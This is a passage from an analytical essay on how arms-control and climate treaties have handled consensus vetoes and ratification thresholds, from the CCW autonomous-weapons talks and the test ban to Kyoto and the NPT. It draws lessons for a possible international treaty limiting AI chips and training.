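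Reactions varied with what people had expected. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge it was disappointing "but could have been much worse". That assessment seems fair, since a determined objector could have prevented any mandate.

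### Four treaties that got around a veto

States have avoided the need for consensus in arms talks before. Some left the forum and wrote a treaty among themselves, and others took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide.

| Treaty | Where states adopted it | Support | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Separate conference in Oslo, with a two-thirds rule | 122 states signed in December 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
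| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Separate conference in Dublin, with a vote available if consensus failed | 107 states adopted it and 94 signed that December | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly, after a consensus conference failed | 154 for, 3 against, 23 abstaining | Russia and India; the United States signed but never ratified |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | UN conference that could decide by vote | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | All nine nuclear-armed states and almost all their allies |

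**Landmines.** In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict antipersonnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to conclude one by the end of the following year. During the final negotiations the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other states refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. In the CCW it could have vetoed any text that lacked those terms.

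Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty's effect on countries that haven't joined is harder to establish. In 2014 the United States limited its own use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, which brought it close to the treaty's rules. President Trump's administration lifted that limit in 2020. President Biden's administration restored it in 2022, then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid them there on a large scale.

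Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw from the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. All of them border Russia, a heavily armed state that never joined, and Al-Monitor links the European withdrawals to Russian threats. The treaty therefore lost members where giving up mines had come to look most dangerous. Under the treaty's terms, Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal during the war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. About 160 states remain in the treaty.

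Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which don't explode at first and then injure people years later. When the CCW's member states could not agree in 2006 to negotiate on these weapons, Norway started separate treaty talks. Within months the United States dropped its opposition to CCW negotiations on them. The prospect of a treaty made elsewhere seems to have changed its position.

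The states that went to Dublin still had to consider the absent powers. Several participants were American allies, and the treaty lets members take part in military operations with non-members that use cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States and other major producers supported a weaker protocol in the CCW. About 50 states rejected it, many because they feared it would undermine the ban they had already joined. Because the CCW works by consensus, supporters of the stronger rule could also block a weaker one.

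Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and cited the political climate among its reasons. This suggests the treaty banning them had some effect on a company in a non-member state. The treaty did not stop Russia and Ukraine from using cluster munitions after 2022, or the United States from sending them to Ukraine from 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

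The United States had made consensus a condition of joining talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exporting conventional weapons. At the final conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week. Major exporters had helped write it, and the United States voted in favour. China abstained but joined in 2020, which is some evidence that a state can come to support a treaty it did not support at first. But President Trump announced in 2019 that the United States would not become a party.

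**Nuclear weapons.** Many states without nuclear weapons had lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2017 they convened a conference through the General Assembly that could decide by vote, and nuclear-armed states could not stop it. The conference adopted a treaty that bans possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all of them continue to modernise their arsenals. The treaty may add to the stigma around these weapons, but it has not visibly led any government to give them up.

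### Whether to leave the CCW

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on a weapon achieve little without the states that make it. Japan's government took this view in 2024, according to 日本時事新聞, which adds that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show how serious that worry can become. The blinding lasers protocol shows that consensus can produce a ban that includes the major powers, although armies had much less invested in those lasers than they now have in autonomous weapons.

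However, a state can take part in talks for years without accepting any limit. After 13 years, the CCW has produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons for the United States or Russia, and the majority has given up stronger language to keep them in the talks. A treaty made outside the CCW would probably set strong rules for perhaps a hundred states, few of which lead in the technology, while staying in the CCW may produce weak rules for everyone or no rules at all.

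A treaty among willing states would be useful but fragile. Some of the harm is additive, in the sense used for Barrett's game above. If a country gives up weapons that attack people unpredictably, civilians are safer wherever its forces fight, whatever Russia does. But a member at war with a non-member would be under pressure to leave, much as the Baltic states were. Compliance would also be harder to check than for mines, because the same drone may attack with or without an operator's approval depending on its software. States could pursue such a treaty while continuing to talk in the CCW, as Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged just before the conference.

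A middle course, used for the Arms Trade Treaty, is to negotiate by consensus for as long as possible and take the finished text to the General Assembly if a few states block it. This worked in 2013 because a finished text existed and the three states that blocked it were not the leading exporters. The autonomous weapons talks have no draft treaty yet, and the objectors include two of the largest military powers.

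The General Assembly has so far only asked the CCW to act. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly usually votes on such drafts in December. Even if adopted, this one would leave the negotiations in the CCW, where the United States and Russia have a veto. When the conference ended, Farge reported that observers and former military officials had called for considering a process outside the CCW, but did not report that any government had proposed starting one.

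## Treaties that wait for particular states to ratify

A state that objects to a treaty adopted by the UN General Assembly may still be able to keep it from taking effect. In 1996, the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) over India's objection. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, but it takes effect only 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. India is on the list, so it has a veto. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not require any particular state to ratify it, but Russia gained a similar veto when the United States pulled out.

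### Why the test ban lists 44 states

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus, negotiated the CTBT from 1994 to 1996. Many delegations would have accepted a simple count of ratifications for the treaty to take effect. Japan suggested 30, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. Sweden proposed 40, including the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Johnson (2009), an analyst who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that Russia, Britain, France and later China also wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan. Those three had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could build them. Britain's ambassador argued that a simple count would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

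The negotiators did not want to list India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers, because that might seem to recognise a status the Non-Proliferation Treaty denies them, so they chose a neutral criterion. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty's Annex 2 lists members of the Conference on Disarmament with nuclear power or research reactors. This included the three states without singling them out, but it also gave a veto to 36 states besides them and the five declared powers. The 36 include Egypt, Iran and North Korea, none of which has ratified.

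Two drafts from early 1996 would have made it harder for a few states to block the treaty. Iran proposed requiring ratification by 65 of the 68 states that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear technology, so three refusals would not have stopped it. Australia proposed a long list of required states, with a conference after two years that could waive the requirement. The United States would have preferred a more flexible rule, and France came to agree, but Johnson writes that both noticed the danger too late. Delegates had left the question until last because it had been settled easily at the end of the chemical weapons talks. When they reached it, they faced a September deadline, and China, Russia and Britain called their demand non-negotiable.

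India had warned of its objections for months. It wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarm on a timetable, which they would never accept. Many delegates suspected that India mainly wanted to keep its own nuclear options open. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, rejected any wording that would affect India's sovereign right to decide whether to join. In July she said that countries insisting on India's inclusion did not want the treaty to enter into force.

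Johnson thinks the major powers did want a workable treaty by that stage, and the concessions they traded on other articles support this. Still, a government that had accepted the ban reluctantly would lose little if the treaty never took effect, and one European diplomat called the entry-into-force article "Britain's Revenge".

### How India's veto survived the vote

In August 1996 India blocked consensus in Geneva on the test ban treaty. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013. The Assembly left the test ban text unchanged, including the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The majority was large enough to rewrite that article, but a change could have lost the support of Russia, China or Britain, which had made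 the list a condition. India was therefore still able to keep the treaty from entering into force, even though it had failed to prevent its adoption.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the states that must ratify it before it can take effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

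With this many states missing, the list no longer puts much pressure on any of them. In Barrett's model, requiring everyone's participation stops free riding because a single refusal would make the treaty fail. But if Egypt ratified, the treaty would still need eight more ratifications to take effect, so Egypt would give up some freedom of action without getting a legally binding ban in return. Each government can also cite another's failure to ratify as a reason for holding out. Johnson urged China in 2009 to ratify without waiting for the United States, but China has not done so.

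The treaty lets the states that have ratified it hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement. A 2025 declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry urged the nine holdout states to ratify and regretted that one state had withdrawn its ratification.

### What works without entry into force

Governments built much of the test ban's verification system anyway. In 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network that monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network was about 60 percent complete when North Korea conducted its first test in 2006, but 20 of its stations detected the small explosion. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities now operate. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications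 as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding shortfalls threatened the monitoring.

The Commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because states can demand an inspection only once the treaty is in force. This matters most for very small explosions, which the stations may fail to detect or identify.

The nuclear powers have also observed a voluntary moratorium on testing. Russia has not tested since Soviet times, the United States has not tested since 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped. North Korea, the only country to have tested openly in this century, did so six times between 2006 and 2017. None of these tests led the five declared powers to resume. This weakens the case for putting India on the list, since the others held back even though India refused to join.

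That restraint is now less secure. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported for the Associated Press that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Inspectors might have helped settle that dispute. At the end of August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief was still warning against resuming tests. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179 states, but whether the treaty takes effect does not depend on that total.

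### The arithmetic of the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The number of states was easy to reach, but the emissions threshold depended on a few large emitters, above all the United States with 36.1 percent and Russia with 17.4 percent.

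| Industrialised countries staying out | Share that the others could supply | Could the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia alone | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States alone | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, narrowly |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

No country had a veto when governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol's rule for entry into force. Russia gained one in 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The remaining countries' combined share of emissions then exceeded the required minimum by only 8.9 percentage points, about half of Russia's share. Japan, with 8.5 percent, fell just short of having a veto too.

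The American withdrawal also made the protocol less profitable for Russia. Russian emissions had fallen by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia expected to have unused emission allowances to sell, and the United States would have been the largest buyer. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites estimates from 2001 that Russia could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year. By 2004, an estimate that accounted for the American withdrawal put the figure between $150 million and $2 billion. The withdrawal therefore left Russia with less to gain from the protocol itself and more power to demand something else in return for ratifying it.

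### What Russia obtained, and whether it bought ratification

At a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, governments nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes a year. Other countries needed Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol by then, which probably helped it win the increase. But the larger credit can't have been enough to secure ratification, because Russia waited another three years. It already had more emission allowances than it needed, so extra ones were useful mainly to sell, and the market had lost its main customer.

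The case for a trade in 2004 is much stronger. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union's main objection was that Russia kept its domestic gas prices low. In April, Aslund (2004), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed Kyoto ratification as the way to settle the dispute. In May the two sides reached a WTO deal that required Russia to raise industrial gas prices only gradually, to well below world levels. President Putin said that the EU "has met us halfway" and that this had helped Moscow's attitude to Kyoto, according to Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004). He promised faster progress towards ratification but did not guarantee that Russia would ratify.

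Russia's envoy to the EU had said that month that ratification would depend on whether Russia's interests were met in other areas, such as the WTO. Henry and Sundstrom also interviewed Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense. Golub said the group had acted as a go-between and suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand for world-level gas prices. This is direct testimony about an exchange, but it comes from an organisation with an interest in making its role seem important.

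Putin denied making a formal bargain, and neither side ever acknowledged one. Russia had also announced in 2002, well before the trade deal, that it would ratify. Several people interviewed by Henry and Sundstrom thought Putin wanted to show that Russia belonged with Europe, and some believed he had favoured ratification all along and was waiting to see what he could get. Part of the delay may have come from real doubt about whether Russia could stay within its emissions limit. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that rapid economic growth would soon push emissions over it. Economists at Environmental Defense replied that even if the economy doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 percent of what the protocol allowed.

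There is good evidence that Russia delayed ratifying Kyoto partly to obtain concessions and that the WTO deal brought ratification forward, but it does not establish that Russia would have refused without the deal. The EU had its own reasons to want a trade agreement, so not all of its concession was made in exchange for ratification. Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol* adds that the EU had hinted at visa-free travel for Russians, which never came.

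Russia delivered its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. Russia did not join the WTO until 2012. It did little at first to carry out the protocol, and in 2007 it became the last industrialised country to submit a full inventory of its emissions. It took on no new target when the protocol's first period ended in 2012. The EU's concession in the WTO talks had helped to secure the ratification that the protocol needed, but it gave Russia no lasting reason to cut emissions.

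### How other treaties set the threshold

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain and Soviet Union, plus 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 listed states | September 1996 | No |
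| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | Any 60 states | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members | September 2024 | No, as of late October 2026 |

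The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much a treaty's entry into force can depend on which states it requires to ratify. The three states it named had sponsored the treaty and wanted it in force. China and France, which also had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. If the treaty had required their ratification too, it would have taken effect at least 22 years later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, so a reluctant United States could not block it by waiting. The 65th state ratified in October 1996. The Clinton administration told the Senate that if the country missed the date, it would lose senior posts and a say in early decisions at the organisation the convention would create. The Senate gave its approval five days before the convention took effect. If the convention had required US ratification, the United States could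 have waited without missing anything. The pressure worked because Washington wanted to help run the new organisation, and it may be weaker where a state expects to lose more from the rules than it gains from a seat.

The Paris Agreement set a percentage of emissions that ratifying countries had to account for, but this did not create a Kyoto-style veto because the emissions of all countries counted. China and the United States together had about 38 percent, so the other countries' 62 percent would have been enough without them. The agreement also took effect quickly in large part because it required little of its members, with each country setting its own emissions target. The United States has since left, but the agreement remains in force because the threshold applied only to its start.

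A treaty with a low ratification threshold can take effect without the countries that matter most. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, took effect without the United States or Russia. A low threshold also does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect quickly. Of the 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention, only the European Union had ratified by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. The EU's counts as one, but the EU is not a Council of Europe member, and at least three of the remaining four must come from members.

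### Choosing a threshold for an AI limit

A treaty that takes effect only after listed states ratify it protects a state from being bound while a listed rival remains free. For a cap on AI training, the United States and China would each probably insist on the other's ratification. Listing both would add little risk of delay if neither would observe the cap alone, because each could then block the cap in practice even if it weren't listed. Any other state should be listed only for the same reason. A country that could host a few data centres might be worth recruiting, but its ratification should not be required if the cap could work without it.

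Drafters could also let a treaty take effect for some states before every required state has ratified. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, requires ratification by every country in the region but lets each government waive that condition for itself. Governments could therefore start early or wait until a neighbour they worried about had ratified. A right to withdraw gives states similar protection, as in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which a party could leave on six months' notice if a rival's tests endangered its supreme interests. An AI treaty might need a shorter notice period, since a rival could train a much more capable model in six months.

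A percentage threshold would have to be based on some measure, most obviously computing power. If one country held 60 percent of the world's AI chips, any threshold above 40 percent would give it a veto, just as naming it in the treaty as a required ratifier would. As the Kyoto figures show, the drafters would also have to check which combinations of absent states could block the treaty, and repeat the calculation as new data centres changed the shares.

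## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that stayed outside

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 needed only 43 ratifications to take effect, and it now has 191 parties. It lets five of them keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from acquiring any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. People who write about AI treaties often cite the NPT because it began with a minority of the world's states and spread to almost all of them.

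### What each side promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons.

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the exchange in its first six articles. Article I bars the five nuclear states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars every other party from receiving or making them. Under Article III, the non-nuclear states let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. Every party also agrees not to export such material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state without inspections.

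In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours, but the parties never set up the service. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

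Some of the treaty's promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can discover that a non-nuclear state has hidden enriched uranium. But Article VI, the promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, has no deadline and no inspectors, so a nuclear power can keep its arsenal for decades and still claim to be willing to negotiate.

The terms are also very hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board. The parties have never adopted an amendment.

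### How West Germany bargained before it ratified

Many states had no plans for a bomb and gained from their neighbours' promises not to build one, but others needed persuading. American protection gave allies such as Japan less reason to want their own weapons. South Korea ratified in 1975 under pressure from the United States and Canada, which were to supply its reactors. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined in 1994. In return it received reactor fuel, American aid and assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia would respect its borders, though Russia broke its assurance in 2014.

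West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but only in a treaty with its Western allies. The NPT would require it to make the same promise to the Soviet Union. One US diplomat found no supporter of the treaty among the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister, was ready to break up the governing coalition over it. Other opponents could appear willing to negotiate by asking what a good treaty would look like, while implying that nobody could write one.

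*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a 1967 briefing paper for President Johnson, said that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew they would face tremendous pressure to sign. Washington also made concessions and wrote some West German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the paper.

West Germany was able to delay the treaty even though the text did not list it among the states that had to ratify. The treaty could not take effect without Soviet ratification, and the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany signed. The United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union. The West German election of September 1969 ended the deadlock by bringing Willy Brandt, who favoured signing, to power. His government signed in November, and the treaty took effect the following March.

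Signing did not yet bind West Germany, so it kept bargaining. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces the 19-point statement the government issued when it signed. The government would not ratify until the IAEA had agreed inspection rules with Euratom, the European nuclear organisation that already inspected West German plants. It wanted inspectors to check nuclear material only at certain strategic points, and it did not want non-nuclear states to bear an unfair share of the cost. It also stated its understanding that NATO would continue to protect West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom reached their agreement in 1973, and West Germany ratified in May 1975 with a six-point declaration.

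These demands concerned how the treaty would work, and other states could meet most of them without weakening the ban. A government that wanted nuclear weapons would have been much harder to satisfy.

### What non-nuclear states got for making the treaty permanent

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts that when the parties met that year, many developing countries feared that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever. It would also remove any later chance to threaten not to renew the treaty.

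Supporters of indefinite extension had a clear majority, as the conference's president told delegates (United Nations, 1995). But the parties wanted to decide by consensus if they could, because a permanent treaty that a large minority had openly opposed would have had less authority. The minority could therefore ask for concessions in return for not forcing a vote.

Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to new commitments. The resulting package strengthened the five-yearly review conferences and set out a disarmament programme: a test ban by 1996, talks on a treaty covering bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. It also called for further assurances to non-nuclear states against nuclear attack, and for suppliers to sell nuclear goods only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. A separate resolution endorsed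 a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states regard that resolution as the reason they agreed to the extension, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

When the non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they gave up their power to let it expire in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers could put off. Governments finished the text of a nuclear test ban on time, but it is not in force. They have never concluded a treaty to ban the production of bomb material, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia dismantled thousands of warheads, though the end of the Cold War explains much of that.

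### Three states that never joined and one that left

India objects that the 1967 cutoff permanently excludes it from recognised nuclear status. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. Several suppliers cut back their trade, and exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their rules. From 1992 the group barred most sales to any state outside the recognised five that did not open its entire nuclear complex to inspection. India also faced technology sanctions after its 1998 tests. Staying out of the treaty left India free to build an arsenal, which SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates at 190 warheads (National Herald, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI*, 2026).

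Pakistan has long tied its position on the treaty to India's. Its arsenal, an estimated 170 warheads, gave it a deterrent against its larger neighbour. The United States cut off most aid in 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear programme and imposed further sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, then lifted many of them in 2001 when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Pakistan has no exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules, although China has built reactors there.

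Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists it among the nine nuclear-armed states. Nuclear suppliers' export rules make it hard for Israel to import a power reactor, and it has none. Arab governments raise its arsenal at NPT meetings. But Israel has avoided inspections of its main nuclear site. Because it has never openly declared a test, it has also avoided the sanctions that India and Pakistan faced after theirs. American support has shielded it too.

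North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it reactors. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 after a dispute with inspectors, but suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it argued that it had already served nearly all of the notice period and could leave the next day.

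The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council that February for breaking its inspection agreement. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) notes that the treaty's parties never agreed on a statement about the withdrawal. The count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. Its nuclear weapons now make an attack on it very dangerous, but it has been under severe UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006.

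The penalties for staying outside the treaty have depended heavily on how much other governments wanted from each state. The United States relaxed its penalties on Pakistan when it needed an ally. India eventually offered a large market and a partnership against China, while North Korea had little comparable to offer.

### How India obtained nuclear trade without joining

In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to resume civil nuclear trade with India. To carry out the deal, the United States needed the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive their 1992 rule. The group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the waiver.

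In August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected to an American draft that would exempt India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trade rules. Almost half the group's members proposed about 50 amendments in total, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The six countries wanted nuclear trade with India to end if it tested another weapon. They also wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions.

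By the night of 5 September, after two days of talks in Vienna, only a few objectors remained. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan 2008) lists Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China, which said it needed clearance from Beijing. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that the objectors were a problem as a group, but "none of them wanted to be the last man standing", so American and Indian officials lobbied them one at a time. Bush reportedly called China's president (Pacific Forum 2019). One European diplomat said several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

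Varadarajan's source said New Zealand gave way last, whereas Pacific Forum describes Austria and Ireland as holding out after New Zealand had accepted. Either way, each remaining objector could still legally have vetoed the waiver, but would have had to defy Washington and New Delhi with fewer and fewer other states on its side.

The objectors did get some concessions. India's foreign minister publicly repeated a pledge not to test nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) bases the exemption partly on India's commitments "as reiterated" that day. The objectors also received assurances that no member intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become void if India tested.

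But the waiver itself provides only for consultations in such a case. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out that the group would need consensus to cut off trade, so one member could block a cutoff. Before the waiver, a single member could have kept India out of this trade, but afterwards a state that wanted to punish India had to persuade all the others or stop only its own exports.

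India still had to negotiate with each supplier. Australia agreed in principle to sell it uranium in 2014 but did not sign the deal that would let exports begin until July 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate* (2026). Nuclear power supplies only 3 percent of India's electricity, but India can now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons programme closed to inspectors, which no non-nuclear member of the NPT may do.

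### Why review conferences fail and the treaty continues

The NPT's parties meet every five years to review the treaty. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but they have never used one to adopt a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

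The 2026 conference also failed, mainly over Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On 22 May, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

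By then the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. Despite their quarrels, the five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Russian objections apparently led negotiators to drop paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) also reports that negotiators removed or weakened language on no first use and on a successor to New START, the expired US-Russian arms treaty.

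On the last day, the United States proposed adopting only the section on improving the review process. Russia and China opposed this, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Iran objected too.

When a review conference fails to agree on a final document, every party's legal duties stay in place. States took on those duties when they ratified the treaty, which has needed no renewal since 1995. A final document can interpret the treaty or add political promises, but it does not amend it. IAEA inspections also continue, because they are based on separate agreements with each state. A state that blocks a final document therefore risks far less than it would if its refusal ended the treaty, and the nuclear powers may prefer no document to one that asks them to disarm faster.

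Repeated failure may still make members less willing to stay. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Withdrawal, unlike a failed conference, would affect inspections.

### How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI

The NPT is good evidence that a limit on AI can start without everyone's consent and later attract nearly every state, including some that first objected. A limit can also be useful while several dangerous states remain outside it, because each country that gives up the bomb removes one source of risk. However, China and France took more than twenty years to join the NPT, and AI capabilities change much faster than bomb designs.

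Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, uses the NPT as a precedent to criticise a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for democracies to coordinate AI rules and restrict adversaries' access to chips. Ryan argues that the NPT and the IAEA were for "rivals as well as friends", and that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. The first point is strong, since Washington and Moscow sponsored the treaty together. The second fits the history less well, because most members accepted a division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that they could not change, and a small group of suppliers made its own export rules outside the treaty.

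Inspectors could enforce the nuclear treaty partly because bombs need rare materials. The possible counterparts in AI are the chips used for training and a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system.

| Question | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it? | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few advanced factories | Developers with enough chips; afterwards anyone with access can copy them |
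| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, at declared sites, by weight and radiation | Yes, if they can track sales and visit data centres | No, a copy leaves the original in place |
| How much is needed? | The IAEA's benchmark is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Less for a given capability as training methods improve | One copy, plus chips to run it |
| Can a state prove it has given it up? | Largely, by accounting for past production | Largely, by destroying chips or placing them under guard | No, because a hidden copy may remain |

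Chips are therefore the closer match. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of power. But ordinary businesses already own huge numbers of chips, and the same chip can run a permitted service one day and train a forbidden model the next.

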